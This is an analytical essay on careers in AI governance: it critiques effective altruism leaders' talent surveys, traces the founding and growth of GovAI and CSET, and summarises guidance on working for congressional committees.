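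### The surveys of 2017 to 2019

Most respondents were senior staff at organisations founded by effective altruists, and most answered around the time of the EA Leaders Forum, an invitation-only meeting in Oakland, California. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports answers from 38 people, a response rate of 86%, including five from Open Philanthropy and three each from the Future of Humanity Institute and 80,000 Hours itself. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports answers from 37 people, about two-thirds of those approached.

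Both surveys asked respondents which skills their own organisation needed and which the community as a whole needed. In 2018 the questions covered the next five years, and respondents could choose up to six skills for each. The table shows how many people named each of five skills. "Operations" means the work of running an organisation, such as budgets, offices and recruitment.

| Skill | Community, 2017 | Own organisation, 2017 | Community, 2018 | Own organisation, 2018 |
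|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and policy experts | 23 | 6 | 23 | 7 |
| Operations | 13 | 10 | 21 | 20 |
| Machine learning or AI expertise | 14 | 9 | 19 | 11 |
| Management | 18 | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| Generalist researchers | 13 | 20 | 14 | 19 |

A mention counts the same whether the respondent thought the skill came first or sixth. The surveys also didn't list AI governance as an option. A government and policy expert might work on pandemics or farm animals, while a respondent who wanted more AI strategists might have ticked "generalist researchers". We therefore can't tell from the surveys how many of the 23 had AI in mind, though given who they were, most of them probably did.

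80,000 Hours took the similar 2018 results as a reason to be more confident in those from 2017. This was a weak check, because both surveys covered largely the same organisations and 80,000 Hours had emailed the previous year's participants to fill gaps. The same people could have held the same mistaken opinion in both years.

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which organised the forum, ran the survey in 2019 with help from 80,000 Hours. Of the 56 people who received it, 33 answered. They still wanted government and policy experts, but operations, the biggest need of 2018, had dropped to sixth place. The other constraint they mentioned most often was a lack of capacity to manage people and train newcomers. More applicants, however good, would not help such an organisation until somebody had time to supervise them.

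### Why few leaders wanted policy experts for themselves

In 2018, more than three times as many respondents wanted policy experts for the community as for their own organisation. 80,000 Hours remarked that it was unclear where respondents thought these experts should work. They might have wanted effective altruists to join government, work on policy at organisations outside the community, or found new policy organisations. The difference matters to graduates because they can apply for existing government jobs, which effective altruist organisations neither offer nor control, but not for jobs at organisations that have yet to be founded.

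The difference has an innocent explanation. The employers named in the surveys were mostly charities, research institutes and grantmakers, along with DeepMind and, in 2018, OpenAI, and none was a government body. The head of a charity evaluator could sensibly think the movement needed people in Washington without wanting to hire one. If this explanation is correct, 80,000 Hours was right to direct its readers to employers outside the movement.

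But the same explanation makes the answers less informative. A leader who needs operations staff has probably tried to recruit some and will have to pay them. The same leader can say that the community needs policy experts without having to pay any or having experience of hiring them. So respondents had the least first-hand knowledge of the need they named most often. Muehlhauser's 2021 complaint that there were too few longtermists to work on AI governance is better evidence in this respect, because he had been trying to fund them.

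### The price of a security official

The 2018 survey also asked how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to add each of five kinds of person to the community immediately. The five included someone who could get a job in AI strategy research at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Future of Humanity Institute, someone who could get a senior post in US government security involving AI, and someone who could do technical safety research at a leading organisation. Only 18 people answered, the fewest for any question.

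| Able to work as | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy researcher | $190,000 | $1.43 million | $3.95 million | $10 million |
| Senior US security official | $450,000 | $2.5 million | $11.83 million | $21.5 million |
| Technical AI safety researcher | $350,000 | $2.5 million | $3.29 million | $8.2 million |

The second row of the table that 80,000 Hours published is missing its label. It must be the official's, because the labelled rows follow the order of the question, which listed the official second. The medians for the other two kinds of person, a researcher on biological risks and a China specialist, were about $1 million.

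A few very large answers can raise the mean of the 18 responses far above what most people said, while barely affecting the median. For example, a single answer of $100 million would contribute $5.6 million to the mean, nearly half of the official's mean. The answers varied a lot. For the official, the 90th percentile is almost 50 times the 10th.

The choice of average changes the ranking. By the mean, the official is worth 3.6 times as much as the technical researcher, and the strategy researcher is also worth somewhat more than the technical researcher. By the median, the official and the technical researcher are worth the same, and the strategy researcher is worth 43% less. A funder who thought all 18 respondents equally likely to be right would use the mean, but one or two answers would then largely determine the result. Everyone was valuing the same imaginary person, so much of the spread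 must come from disagreement or confusion. The median is therefore probably the safer guide, and it doesn't support ranking AI policy above technical research.

These figures also don't measure the value of choosing a career. The question assumes that the person can get the job, which is most of the difficulty for a senior security post. With Bowerman's figure of a 10% chance of reaching a senior role, the median of $2.5 million falls to $250,000 for someone just starting out, before allowing for the years it would take. The question is also about adding a new person to the community, so the figures don't subtract what an existing member would have achieved in another career.

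Respondents may also have meant different things by a dollar. 80,000 Hours pointed out that some may have imagined Open Philanthropy cutting that year's grants for long-term causes, while others imagined it giving up its "last dollar", which might go to global health in thirty years. Someone who thought the last dollar would do little good could name a huge sum without valuing the official unusually highly.

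### Quick answers from a small circle

80,000 Hours expected that many respondents had answered difficult questions quickly, from gut feeling. It reported that in the 2017 survey, many had inverted their answers to one of the trickier questions, giving 1/x where they meant x.

Respondents may also have remembered the previous year's results. 80,000 Hours raised this possibility about another question in the 2018 survey. That question asked how much money would make up for losing a recent senior hire for three years. The median answer had risen from $1 million to $3 million in a year, while the mean had fallen from $8.2 million to $7.4 million. By then, the community had widely discussed such figures and largely accepted them. In May 2019, 80,000 Hours added a notice that the precise numbers were not a reliable guide for job seekers, funders or employers.

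Others objected to the choice of respondents. In a comment on the announcement by 80,000 Hours (2017), Jacy Reese, who had taken the survey, counted respondents by the cause their organisations worked on: 14 in "meta" work (on the movement itself or on choosing between causes), 12.5 on the far future, 3 on poverty and 1.5 on animals. 80,000 Hours replied that it had looked for organisations with full-time staff that had helped found the movement, or whose founders or leaders identified strongly with it, and that it had listed them all. After the 2019 survey, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism conceded that the respondents were some people the Centre found useful to bring together, rather than a definitive set of leaders.

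The longtermist slant matters less for AI policy than for Reese's concern about whether the survey showed which causes were best. Readers who already accept longtermism want to know what longtermists are short of, and longtermists were the right people to ask. Circularity is a more serious problem, because 80,000 Hours was to some extent asking people whether they agreed with it. Its staff and those of Open Philanthropy, its main funder, made up about a fifth of respondents in both 2017 and 2018, and most of the others had probably read its advice. 80,000 Hours then used a survey of leaders as the starting point for its list of priority paths.

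### From "talent gaps" to specific skills

The surveys drew on the idea of a talent gap, which 80,000 Hours had popularised in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). A talent gap is a shortage of people with a given skill, as reported by leaders of organisations. The surveys found that leaders considered people scarcer than money. In 2018, leaders rated how much a lack of talent constrained their organisations at 2.8 out of 4, and a lack of funding at 1.5.

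Many readers understood this to mean that any talented person who applied would be welcome. In November 2018 80,000 Hours accepted part of the blame for the confusion and tried to clear it up in 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*. In April 2019 it put warnings on the 2015 article and both surveys. It now preferred to name the specific skills that a field lacked. Work on AI needed two kinds of policy person:

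- strategy and policy researchers who could do disentanglement research, the rare talent that Flynn had described
- people with enough policy expertise and career capital to hold influential government positions, who also understood and cared about the long-term issues.

Hardly any recent graduates fit either description. Narrower requirements worsen the shortage and make any particular applicant less likely to relieve it. 80,000 Hours itself noted that a reported gap may be evidence that most people can't easily contribute.

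The article also said that 80,000 Hours and other organisations sometimes used "talent constrained" to mean that someone who could take a reasonably important job at an organisation would typically contribute more to it by doing so than by earning to give. This definition doesn't depend on how many jobs there are. An organisation with one vacancy and 200 applicants would qualify if the best applicant was worth more to it than any donation that person could make.

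According to 80,000 Hours, employers short of staff could not easily solve the problem by paying more, because many candidates cared about things besides money and a rise for one person often means a rise for everybody. If an organisation with ten equally paid staff raises all salaries by 10% to attract an eleventh, the hire costs 2.1 times the old salary, made up of 1.1 for the newcomer and 1 for the other ten people's rises. One leader in the 2017 survey guessed that paying 50% more might increase hiring by about 10%.

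The correction was sensible, though it came three years after the original article. It also made the claim of a shortage harder to refute. If every employer turns down a capable applicant, that counts against a general shortage of talent, but it is compatible with a shortage of some skill the applicant lacks.

### Twenty applications and no offer

Three months after 80,000 Hours' correction, a German medical graduate writing under a pseudonym described a year of job hunting in *After one year of applying for EA jobs*. The writer had ranked 16th of about 6,000 medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers, but had applied for 20 positions in longtermist work, movement building and related fields without getting an offer. The writer withdrew three of the applications. GovAI turned the writer down for a project manager's job after a final interview, and an application for a research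 scholarship at the Future of Humanity Institute took 50 hours. Altogether, the applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, and only four of the 20 paid anything for the time.

The rejections hurt more because the writer felt that the community had first said it desperately needed people and then explained, 20 applications later, that it meant capable people. *The career and the community* (2019) likewise called "talent-constrained" a very misleading phrase that had left talented people, especially recent graduates, without jobs and disillusioned with the movement.

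Bad luck of this kind should have been common. According to 80,000 Hours, a typical application process accepts between 1% and 10% of applicants. If someone makes 20 applications, each with an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is about 36% (0.95^20). With a 1% chance per application, it is 82%, and with a 10% chance, it is 12%. A strong candidate should have better odds than the average applicant, but the other applicants were often strong too. The writer knew several people with similar records who had each made at least five applications and failed every time.

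A commenter on *After one year of applying for EA jobs* had done better, getting a place on the same research scholarship and two shorter programmes. They had logged at least 101 hours on applications in 2018 and spent between $1,000 and $5,000, or 10% to 50% of their available savings, travelling from Germany to a conference in San Francisco. People who couldn't afford such a trip presumably had worse chances.

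None of the medical graduate's 20 applications was for a government job. The account is good evidence that the movement's own organisations had few vacancies, but weak evidence of how hard it was to enter a ministry or a legislator's office. 80,000 Hours had also argued that policy, academia and companies could absorb far more people than effective altruist non-profits. That is probably true, but the surveyed leaders did not run those employers and could not say whom the employers wanted.

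### Surveys since 2020

The 2020 leaders' survey covered traits to look for in new members. In the results quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Notes on good judgement and how to develop it*, good judgement scored highest at 5.8, followed by analytical intelligence at 5.1. Both traits would be useful in almost any job, including AI policy.

Two small inquiries in 2023 dealt with AI directly. Justen, Base and Li asked 54 experts, some of them at GovAI, what kind of talent AI safety lacked most, and 19 replied. For *Some talent needs in AI governance*, Sam Clarke talked to a few people who were hiring at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. All of them were interested in people who could develop policies. Unlike the leaders surveyed in 2017, they were describing jobs they might hire for themselves, and the field had lacked the skill they wanted since Flynn's time.

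Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people who attended the 2024 leaders' meeting, now called the Meta Coordination Forum, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how valuable it would be to recruit for various skills over the next five years. Leadership and strategy scored highest, at 6.8, and philosophical training scored 3.0. Government and policy expertise was again among the most valued skills, and respondents agreed more about its value than about that of most other skills. But the organisers had chosen attendees with a particular focus on effective altruism's branding and funding, so few of them may have known much about hiring in AI governance. Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and several said that more time might have changed their answers.

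The 2024 survey improved on the earlier questions about the monetary value of hires by asking about the second choice. On average, respondents valued a senior hire at $1.45 million compared with leaving the post empty, but at only about $455,000 compared with hiring their second choice. The second choice would have provided more than two-thirds of the value. For junior posts, the figures were about $272,000 and $89,000, nearly the same proportion. These estimates cover all kinds of jobs at the respondents' organisations, and Rethink Priorities warned that some people had found the questions confusing. Even so, they suggest that a successful applicant should claim much less credit than the earlier surveys implied.

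The EA Forum page *Meta Coordination Forum* lists memos from the 2025 meeting but no later survey of attendees. The nearest successor is a set of 23 interviews that MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, held in late 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders. Its report on the EA Forum describes organisations that had too few senior people to supervise beginners, so they could hire only people who needed little supervision. In governance, which a minority of the interviews covered, the main shortage was of people with both policy knowledge and direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies existed or how Congress differed from the executive branch. MATS Research concluded that people could not learn enough of this by reading, and recommended placing them in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks.

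## How were GovAI and CSET founded, and what careers did they open?

One of Flynn's reviewers complained in 2017 that the field desperately needed new institutions. Two of the most important soon followed, both funded by Open Philanthropy. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) took its name at Oxford in 2018, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in Washington in early 2019. They prepared people for different jobs because GovAI began with academics studying the largest questions about AI, while CSET began mostly with former officials advising the government on more immediate ones.

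### From Yale to Oxford

GovAI gives its founding year as 2016 in some places and 2018 in others. According to its fullest account, the Global Politics of AI Research Group started at Yale in 2016 and the Governance of AI Program at Oxford in 2017, and Allan Dafoe founded the present centre in 2018 as the successor to both. GovAI's *Head of US Policy*, a 2026 job advertisement, dates the founding to the Yale group.

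Dafoe, previously an assistant professor of political science at Yale, was by then an associate professor at Oxford. The new centre was part of the university's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded in 2005. The institute housed the group and gave it operations staff and colleagues who already took the very long-term future seriously. In its report for 2018, GovAI described a core of five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates, and said it had adopted the new name partly to signal growth. Two recent recruits, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung, together filled the equivalent of one and a half project manager positions.

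The report also mentions £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy, but that went to the whole institute. The other sums were $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, and a $250,000 grant on which the group collaborated with the political scientist Baobao Zhang.

The group produced a lot for five people. Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* examined the Chinese government's AI strategy and built an index of countries' AI potential. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, with Brundage as lead author, surveyed how criminals and hostile states might use AI, and more than 50 news outlets covered it. Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more in a conflict. Most of this work described problems rather than proposing policies.

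### What the research agenda asked

Dafoe drafted *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* in July 2017 and released the first full version on 27 August 2018. He began with a scenario that he considered urgent but not implausible. In a year's time, a leading AI company concludes that with a big push it could develop superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy within 6 to 24 months. The company does not know which abilities would come first or how hard they would be to make safe. Dafoe asked what advice anyone could give the company, or the governments that found out.

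Dafoe divided the research needed to answer this into three parts. The page counts, which follow from the table of contents, show how far the thinking had got on each:

| Part of the agenda | Typical questions | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Technical landscape | How fast and how broadly could AI advance? Can anyone forecast it? How hard is safety? | 19 |
| AI politics | Who would gain or lose power? Could companies or states avoid a race, or end one? | 14 |
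| Ideal governance | Which values and institutions should people aim for? | 4 |

The part on ideal governance, which an official deciding what to do would have turned to first, is by far the shortest. Its brevity fits Flynn's complaint that the field was stuck at its first stage. But length is a crude measure, and the part on politics also covers practical matters such as how states could verify that others were keeping an agreement.

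The agenda deals with extreme risks, and Dafoe listed four sources of catastrophe:

- Lie detection, surveillance and autonomous weapons could make a dictatorship almost impossible to overthrow.
- AI could tempt a great power into a preventive war, or make a crisis escalate faster than people could manage.
- Someone could build broadly superhuman systems whose aims differ from human values.
- Even without any of these disasters, constant competition could force everyone to give up what they value in order to keep up.

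He treated all four as externalities, meaning harms that fall largely on people who didn't cause them. A company that skimps on safety to win a race gets most of the reward if it succeeds, while the rest of the world shares the harm if it fails. Economists usually expect people to do too much of any such activity unless an institution restrains them. Dafoe thought it plausible that the right institutions were close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with the risks. It is doubtful that they would be sufficient for the third risk, since an institution that forbids unsafe systems still needs somebody to work out which ones are safe.

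Dafoe deliberately did not rank the questions. He said he could advise individuals on what to work on, but thought the field needed a vast range of research and that people should specialise according to their interests and comparative advantage. In 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he advised newcomers to get a feel for the subject instead of hunting for the single most neglected problem. 80,000 Hours had chosen AI in nearly the opposite way. Dafoe's approach made sense for building a varied group of experts when nobody knew which expertise would matter. But a funder could not have learned from the agenda which goals to support, and Muehlhauser was still looking for such goals in 2021.

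Newcomers got a reading list and an overview of the subject. Dafoe warned that getting up to speed could take several months, but he thought it took years in a mature field.

### Leaving Oxford

By 2020, GovAI had nine core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators. That year it published two major reports and 15 academic publications. One of the reports proposed a "windfall clause", a promise by AI developers to give away a substantial part of their profits if they captured an extremely large share of the world economy. Developers would make the promise while such profits were still a remote possibility, so it would cost them little. Of the report's six authors, one had since moved to OpenAI, one to the software company GitHub and one, Flynn, to CSET.

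In 2021, DeepMind offered Dafoe a senior job. Oxford would not let him take it and keep his university post, on which GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended. GovAI therefore left Oxford and became an independent non-profit, in June 2021 according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. Its leaders had already been considering a non-profit because it would involve less administration and most members worked elsewhere.

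The original plan was for Dafoe to keep co-leading GovAI. This would have created an obvious conflict of interest, because he was about to work for an AI company and one of the questions in his agenda was when states should take control of such companies. By the time GovAI relaunched, Garfinkel was acting director and Dafoe was president, an advisory role. GovAI also said it did not currently accept money from private companies.

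By July 2022 GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds.

Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the Future of Humanity Institute from hiring or raising money in 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. If GovAI had stayed in the institute, it would have had to move elsewhere in the university or close too.

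### The case for a $55 million think tank

CSET began on a much larger scale, with a grant of $55 million over five years that Open Philanthropy recommended in January 2019. Muehlhauser announced the grant on 28 February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (2019). It was Open Philanthropy's largest grant up to then, according to Wiblin and Harris's *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (2019). Georgetown University called CSET the largest centre in the United States focused on AI and policy.

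CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. Matheny said that demand for AI policy analysis had grown much faster than supply. His view seems compatible with Flynn's advice to keep quiet until the field had something to propose. Officials were asking about China, computer chips and military software, and analysts could answer many of those questions without knowing how to govern superintelligence.

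Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains why it funded the center. If AI kept advancing quickly, governments would face growing pressure to act. Whether they did good or harm could depend on details nobody could yet foresee, so good advisers would help. Open Philanthropy was especially worried about officials in national security and foreign policy, who it thought were often too concerned with technological superiority. It took this view from *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig. Being ahead of a rival does not prevent accidents or what Danzig called emergent effects, which arise from a whole system and cannot be found in any of its parts. Danzig's example was the First World War, and an AI arms race could be another.

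Matheny was unusually well suited to this plan. Defence and intelligence officials respected him, and he served on the commission on AI and national security that Congress set up in 2018. He had also worked in global health and co-founded New Harvest, a charity that promotes animal products made without animals, so Open Philanthropy believed he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money.

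One of CSET's stated goals was to prepare staff, students and affiliates for key roles in the policy community, so people leaving for government would count as a success.

Open Philanthropy called the grant an excellent bet within its "hits-based" approach, in which a few great successes are supposed to make up for many failures, but it gave no probabilities or estimates of benefit. 80,000 Hours applied the same reasoning to careers in AI policy, where it is just as hard to check from a single case.

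### What became of the risks

Open Philanthropy listed several reservations about the grant. The risks of advanced AI were still speculative and poorly understood, so it might easily be too early to give policymakers useful advice. CSET might also prompt premature regulation by drawing attention to AI and security. The case for the grant depended heavily on Matheny, so Open Philanthropy would need to reconsider its support if he left. It also expected any new organisation to run into unforeseen problems.

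Officials wanted CSET's advice almost at once. In June 2019 Helen Toner, its director of strategy, testified to a commission that advises Congress on the risks of dealing with China. She told Wiblin and Harris that the commissioners' written questions were so close to CSET's existing work that she could answer them from colleagues' draft reports. Her main message was that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that treating it like a rocket, as something to keep inside America's borders, would lead to mistakes. She suggested replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" in any sentence about policy to see if the sentence still made sense.

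That was good advice for machine learning in 2019, when researchers freely shared almost everything they found. It applies less well to AI chips, which are physical objects made in a few factories. CSET (2026) counts its early paper on why those chips matter among its most important work.

There is much less evidence that CSET's advice on very advanced AI was timely. In the summer of 2025, CSET held a closed workshop on using AI to automate AI research, a subject it described as still largely absent from policy discussions. More than six years after the grant, officials had apparently paid little attention to one of the developments that most worried CSET's funder.

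The fear of premature regulation mostly did not come true. Congress passed no general law regulating AI developers during the five years of the first grant. The chip export controls introduced in 2022 are a less clear case, since even Muehlhauser was ambivalent about them at first. By 2025 some CSET researchers were worried about too little regulation. Three argued in The Hill that if Congress stopped the states from regulating AI, it would hold back innovation and even endanger national security.

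CSET was supposed to make officials less preoccupied with beating rivals, but it could do the opposite, because a think tank that wants officials' attention has to answer their questions. Its first spring symposium, in April 2025, was titled "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition", and its research priorities for 2026 include comparing the American and Chinese technology industries. Careful work on China can correct an exaggerated fear as easily as feed one. Nobody seems to have measured which effect CSET has had.

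Matheny left CSET after about two years, and Dewey Murdick, its first director of data science, replaced him. Matheny joined the Biden White House in 2021, where, according to the Longterm Wiki, he held senior posts on technology and national security in both the science office and the National Security Council. He became president of RAND in 2022.

Open Philanthropy may have reconsidered its support after Matheny left, but it decided to increase it. It had already recommended a further $8 million in January 2021, and in August it added $38.92 million over three years. The three grants total $101.92 million, more than 30 times what it had given directly to GovAI by the middle of 2022. In a sense the risk came true, but it did little visible damage. Matheny's new job also fitted CSET's aim of supplying people to government, although he had already run IARPA and hardly needed CSET to qualify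 for it.

### Two ways into the field

The founding teams show what kinds of people each institution wanted. GovAI's researchers were mostly political scientists and other academics, many of them early in their careers. Five of the eight founders described in Open Philanthropy's case for CSET had worked in government. They included a CIA specialist on Chinese science, a former chief judge of the military appeals court and a former director of cyber policy plans at the Pentagon. CSET says that from the beginning it has looked for data skills, foreign languages, national security experience and technical expertise.

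Toner had no government background, and her route was closer to one that 80,000 Hours' readers might follow. She took a degree in chemical engineering in Melbourne, advised policymakers and grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, and spent nine months in Beijing studying Chinese AI as a GovAI affiliate before she helped found CSET. Wiblin thought she had advanced incredibly quickly. Her contacts probably helped, since Open Philanthropy was funding CSET, but she had also learned about Chinese AI when few people in Washington had.

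The daily work differed too. A GovAI researcher might spend months on a conceptual question, such as what makes a technology strategically important to a state, and publish the answer in an academic journal. Someone at CSET is more likely to assemble data that officials lack. For a September 2025 report, its researchers examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards to find out who was selling AI to the Chinese military, and found commercial firms working alongside traditional state-owned contractors. The Wall Street Journal reported the results first, and according to CSET they informed congressional oversight of chip exports to China. Such projects suit people who read Chinese or can handle large, messy datasets, and they produce work that a congressional office can use within weeks.

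Toner's view of how to influence policy fits CSET's work. She doubted that people would achieve much through detailed long-term plans, but thought those who understood the technology and cared about the results could make many small improvements. As a large-scale example, she cited Robert Kennedy, who by one biographer's account influenced decisions in the Cuban missile crisis because he thought about civilians more than others in the room did. She also stressed the social side of the work, such as knowing who has to approve a document and what each of them wants.

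GovAI and CSET led to partly overlapping careers. GovAI lists former staff and fellows in government, at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and at think tanks including RAND and CSET. A GovAI researcher who could explain how a company should decide whether a model is safe to release was useful to both companies and governments. Experience at CSET led more naturally to jobs in American security agencies, which generally require US citizenship and often a security clearance. GovAI was therefore usually the better choice for Europeans without US citizenship.

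Some people worked with both GovAI and CSET. Besides Toner and Flynn, the political scientist Remco Zwetsloot was a GovAI affiliate working at CSET in 2020. Toner has advised GovAI since 2021 and was still on its board at the start of 2026, when she was also running CSET.

### Where they stood in 2026

GovAI had nine core researchers in 2020 and only 11 at the start of 2025, if the two counts cover the same kinds of staff. GovAI (2026) reports 17 by the end of 2025, in a total staff of 40. Spending nearly doubled to $11.9 million. GovAI moved from Oxford to London in April 2025 and ran its first fellowship in Washington that autumn.

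The three-month fellowship is now GovAI's main way of bringing people into the field. Fellows carry out a supervised research project, attend seminars and meet people who might employ them. GovAI reported hosting 81 fellows in 2025, although its director gave the figure as 74 in the introduction to the same report. It received 18,000 applications, or about 220 for each place. The odds were slightly worse in 2024, when about 36 people got in from 9,700 applications. Both acceptance rates are well below the 1% to 10% that 80,000 Hours gave as typical for a job.

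About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. The others are mostly in graduate school, temporary jobs or other fields, including technical AI safety. These outcomes are weak evidence of how much the fellowship helps, because people who get through such competitive selection would often have found good jobs without it, and GovAI does not report what happened to applicants it narrowly rejected.

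Longer appointments offer more practical experience. In 2025 GovAI supported 15 research scholars, who usually stay for a year, and lent some of its people to the British technology ministry and the OECD. In 2026 it was also testing a fellowship track for people with experience in communications, operations or policy advocacy, because demand for such staff was growing.

Although GovAI had thousands of applicants for every few dozen places, it was short of senior people. In 2026 it advertised a salary of $170,000 to $205,000 for someone to lead its work on American policy. It had six researchers on the subject and hoped eventually to have dozens of staff, but said its largest constraint was the lack of a dedicated leader. MATS Research had found a similar mismatch elsewhere in the field.

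The research had also become more practical. Anderljung, by then GovAI's research director, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Luca Righetti, another researcher, estimated how far AI could raise the risk of a bioterrorist attack. In his scenario, AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. He estimated that this would cause an average of 12,000 more deaths a year, implying about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Righetti's reviewers reached similar median estimates but were very uncertain. An estimate like this is much closer to what a regulator needs than the broad questions of 2018.

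CSET, by contrast, planned more work on the most advanced AI. According to CSET's *Helen Toner wants to be the people's voice*, it had grown from about 30 people in 2019 to 50 by the time Toner succeeded Murdick in September 2025. She was interim director at first, but CSET's *Helen Toner* no longer described her as interim by August 2026. Security remained the core of CSET's work. In September 2026, it advertised for a *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead* to direct research on how the United States, its allies and its competitors can use AI effectively.

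GovAI and CSET now rely on different donors. GovAI still gets money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), along with the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. CSET does not list Coefficient Giving among the donors it thanks for gifts in 2025. The largest donors it lists are Google's philanthropic arm and Craig Falls, who each gave at least $1 million. Smaller donors include Apple, the chip designer Nvidia and Danzig. Open Philanthropy's last three-year grant to CSET would have run out in about August 2024, though CSET may have had some of the money left after that.

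## What was the advice on Congress and think tanks?

GovAI and CSET could each employ only a few dozen people, but 80,000 Hours thought AI policy had room for hundreds, so most of the others would have to start in more ordinary policy jobs. The guides of the period recommended congressional offices or, for people who preferred research, think tanks. From 2021, Open Philanthropy also funded a fellowship for temporary placements in either.

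### Who writes the bills

Each of the 535 voting members of Congress runs a separate office with its own priorities and hiring practices. A chief of staff manages the office and a legislative director oversees policy. Under them, legislative assistants follow particular issues, legislative correspondents draft replies to voters, and staff assistants answer the phone and greet visitors. In a small House office, one assistant may cover foreign affairs, finance, energy and technology. Senate offices are about three times as large on average, so their assistants can specialise more.

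Committees do most of the detailed work on legislation. A new bill goes to the committee responsible for its subject, whose staff research it, arrange hearings and negotiate changes before members vote. The chair, from the majority party, and the ranking member, who leads the minority, hire separate staffs. Mid-level committee staff are usually called professional staff members, or counsel if they are lawyers.

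Members of Congress seldom write their own bills. 80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing* quotes Senator Ted Kennedy's estimate that staff do 95% of the detailed work of drafting bills and negotiating their final form. It also cites a 2015 dissertation by Sara Hagedorn, who found that even the most junior staff develop ideas and present them to their member.

One of its examples is Julie Chon, who worked in finance for six years before joining the staff of the Senate Banking Committee. After the 2008 financial crisis, she chose two outside experts to brief senators and staff. They helped make the case for strong regulation of derivatives, which appeared in a draft bill shortly afterwards and became an important part of the Dodd–Frank Act. Plenty of other people wanted such rules, so it is unclear how much she changed. But few outsiders can decide which experts senators hear, as she could.

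80,000 Hours also looked at studies of lobbyists who used to work in government. In one, lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost an average of 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. 80,000 Hours inferred that relationships with members of Congress bring influence, and that current staff probably have at least as much influence as former staff. The study suggests that clients pay for access, but it can't show how often access changes a law. An aide who uses a relationship mainly to promote their own views may also soon lose it.

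### Why the guides preferred committees

80,000 Hours thought the best positions were legislative jobs on committees or with party leaders, such as the Speaker of the House. A two-part guide to working in Congress, posted on the EA Forum in April 2021, mostly agreed about committees. Its author had worked on policy in Washington for several years and talked to more than two dozen people with experience of Congress. The first part came fifth among that month's posts (Gertler 2021, *EA Forum Prize*).

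The main reason was how staff spend their time. A junior legislative aide in a House member's office may spend 50% to 75% of the day on letters from voters. Committee staff have no such letters and cover fewer subjects, so they can become experts in them. They also take the lead on the details of bills, and federal agencies pay more attention to them because committees oversee their work.

80,000 Hours heard of several cases in which one person on an appropriations committee's staff had raised or lowered an agency's budget by about $100 million or more. A senior official thought that adding $100 million to a great government programme was equivalent to moving about $50 million to similarly promising work elsewhere. By comparison, 80,000 Hours estimated that a foundation's programme officer could influence at most $10 million to $20 million a year. But these cases, like Bowerman's interviews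 with federal employees, leave out everyone who had no effect. Appropriators also work within an overall spending limit, so extra money for one programme often comes out of another.

The best committee to aim for was not obvious. Authorising committees permit agencies to act and to spend up to a certain amount, while appropriations committees decide each year how much the agencies get. The National AI Initiative Act, which Congress passed as part of a defence bill, authorised $4.8 billion over five years for AI work at the National Science Foundation. That was about $960 million a year, compared with the estimated $510 million the foundation spent on AI in 2020. The act provided none of the new money, so an appropriations aide might have mattered more to AI research than the people who drafted it. In the Senate, the Banking Committee was, surprisingly, responsible for export controls on technology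 such as AI chips.

The preference for committees is open to doubt. Tudor and Warner (2019), in *The Congressional Futures Office*, reported that the number of committee staff had fallen by 35% between 1985 and 2015, and by 42% on the House and Senate science committees. Party leaders had taken over much of the decision-making. In the Congress of 2013 and 2014, about 40% of the biggest bills bypassed committees. Working for party leaders may therefore have been a better way to influence major laws, but 80,000 Hours admitted that it didn't know much about what leadership staff did. Committees were probably still the right choice for AI, a technical subject on which party leaders had no strong views at the time.

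Committee jobs also paid better. The figures 80,000 Hours gave are averages from 2013, so the differences between jobs are more informative than the amounts:

| Job | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative correspondent, personal office | $38,589 | $39,396 |
| Legislative assistant, personal office | $48,395 | $65,043 |
| Legislative director, personal office | $79,804 | $128,555 |
| Professional staff member, committee | $92,189 | $102,714 |
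| Staff director, committee | $167,470 | $162,070 |

Some junior staff had to wait tables or tutor in the evenings to afford living in Washington.

### Getting hired in Congress

The Forum guide gave two reasons for taking a job as a congressional staffer. Members spend only about a quarter of their time on policy and delegate most of the rest of the policy work, so a 25-year-old can have more responsibility in Congress than almost anywhere else. Staff also gain knowledge and contacts that help them get other policy jobs. About 15 effective altruists with relevant experience commented on the guide. They all thought the work could be highly valuable, but disagreed about which reason was more important.

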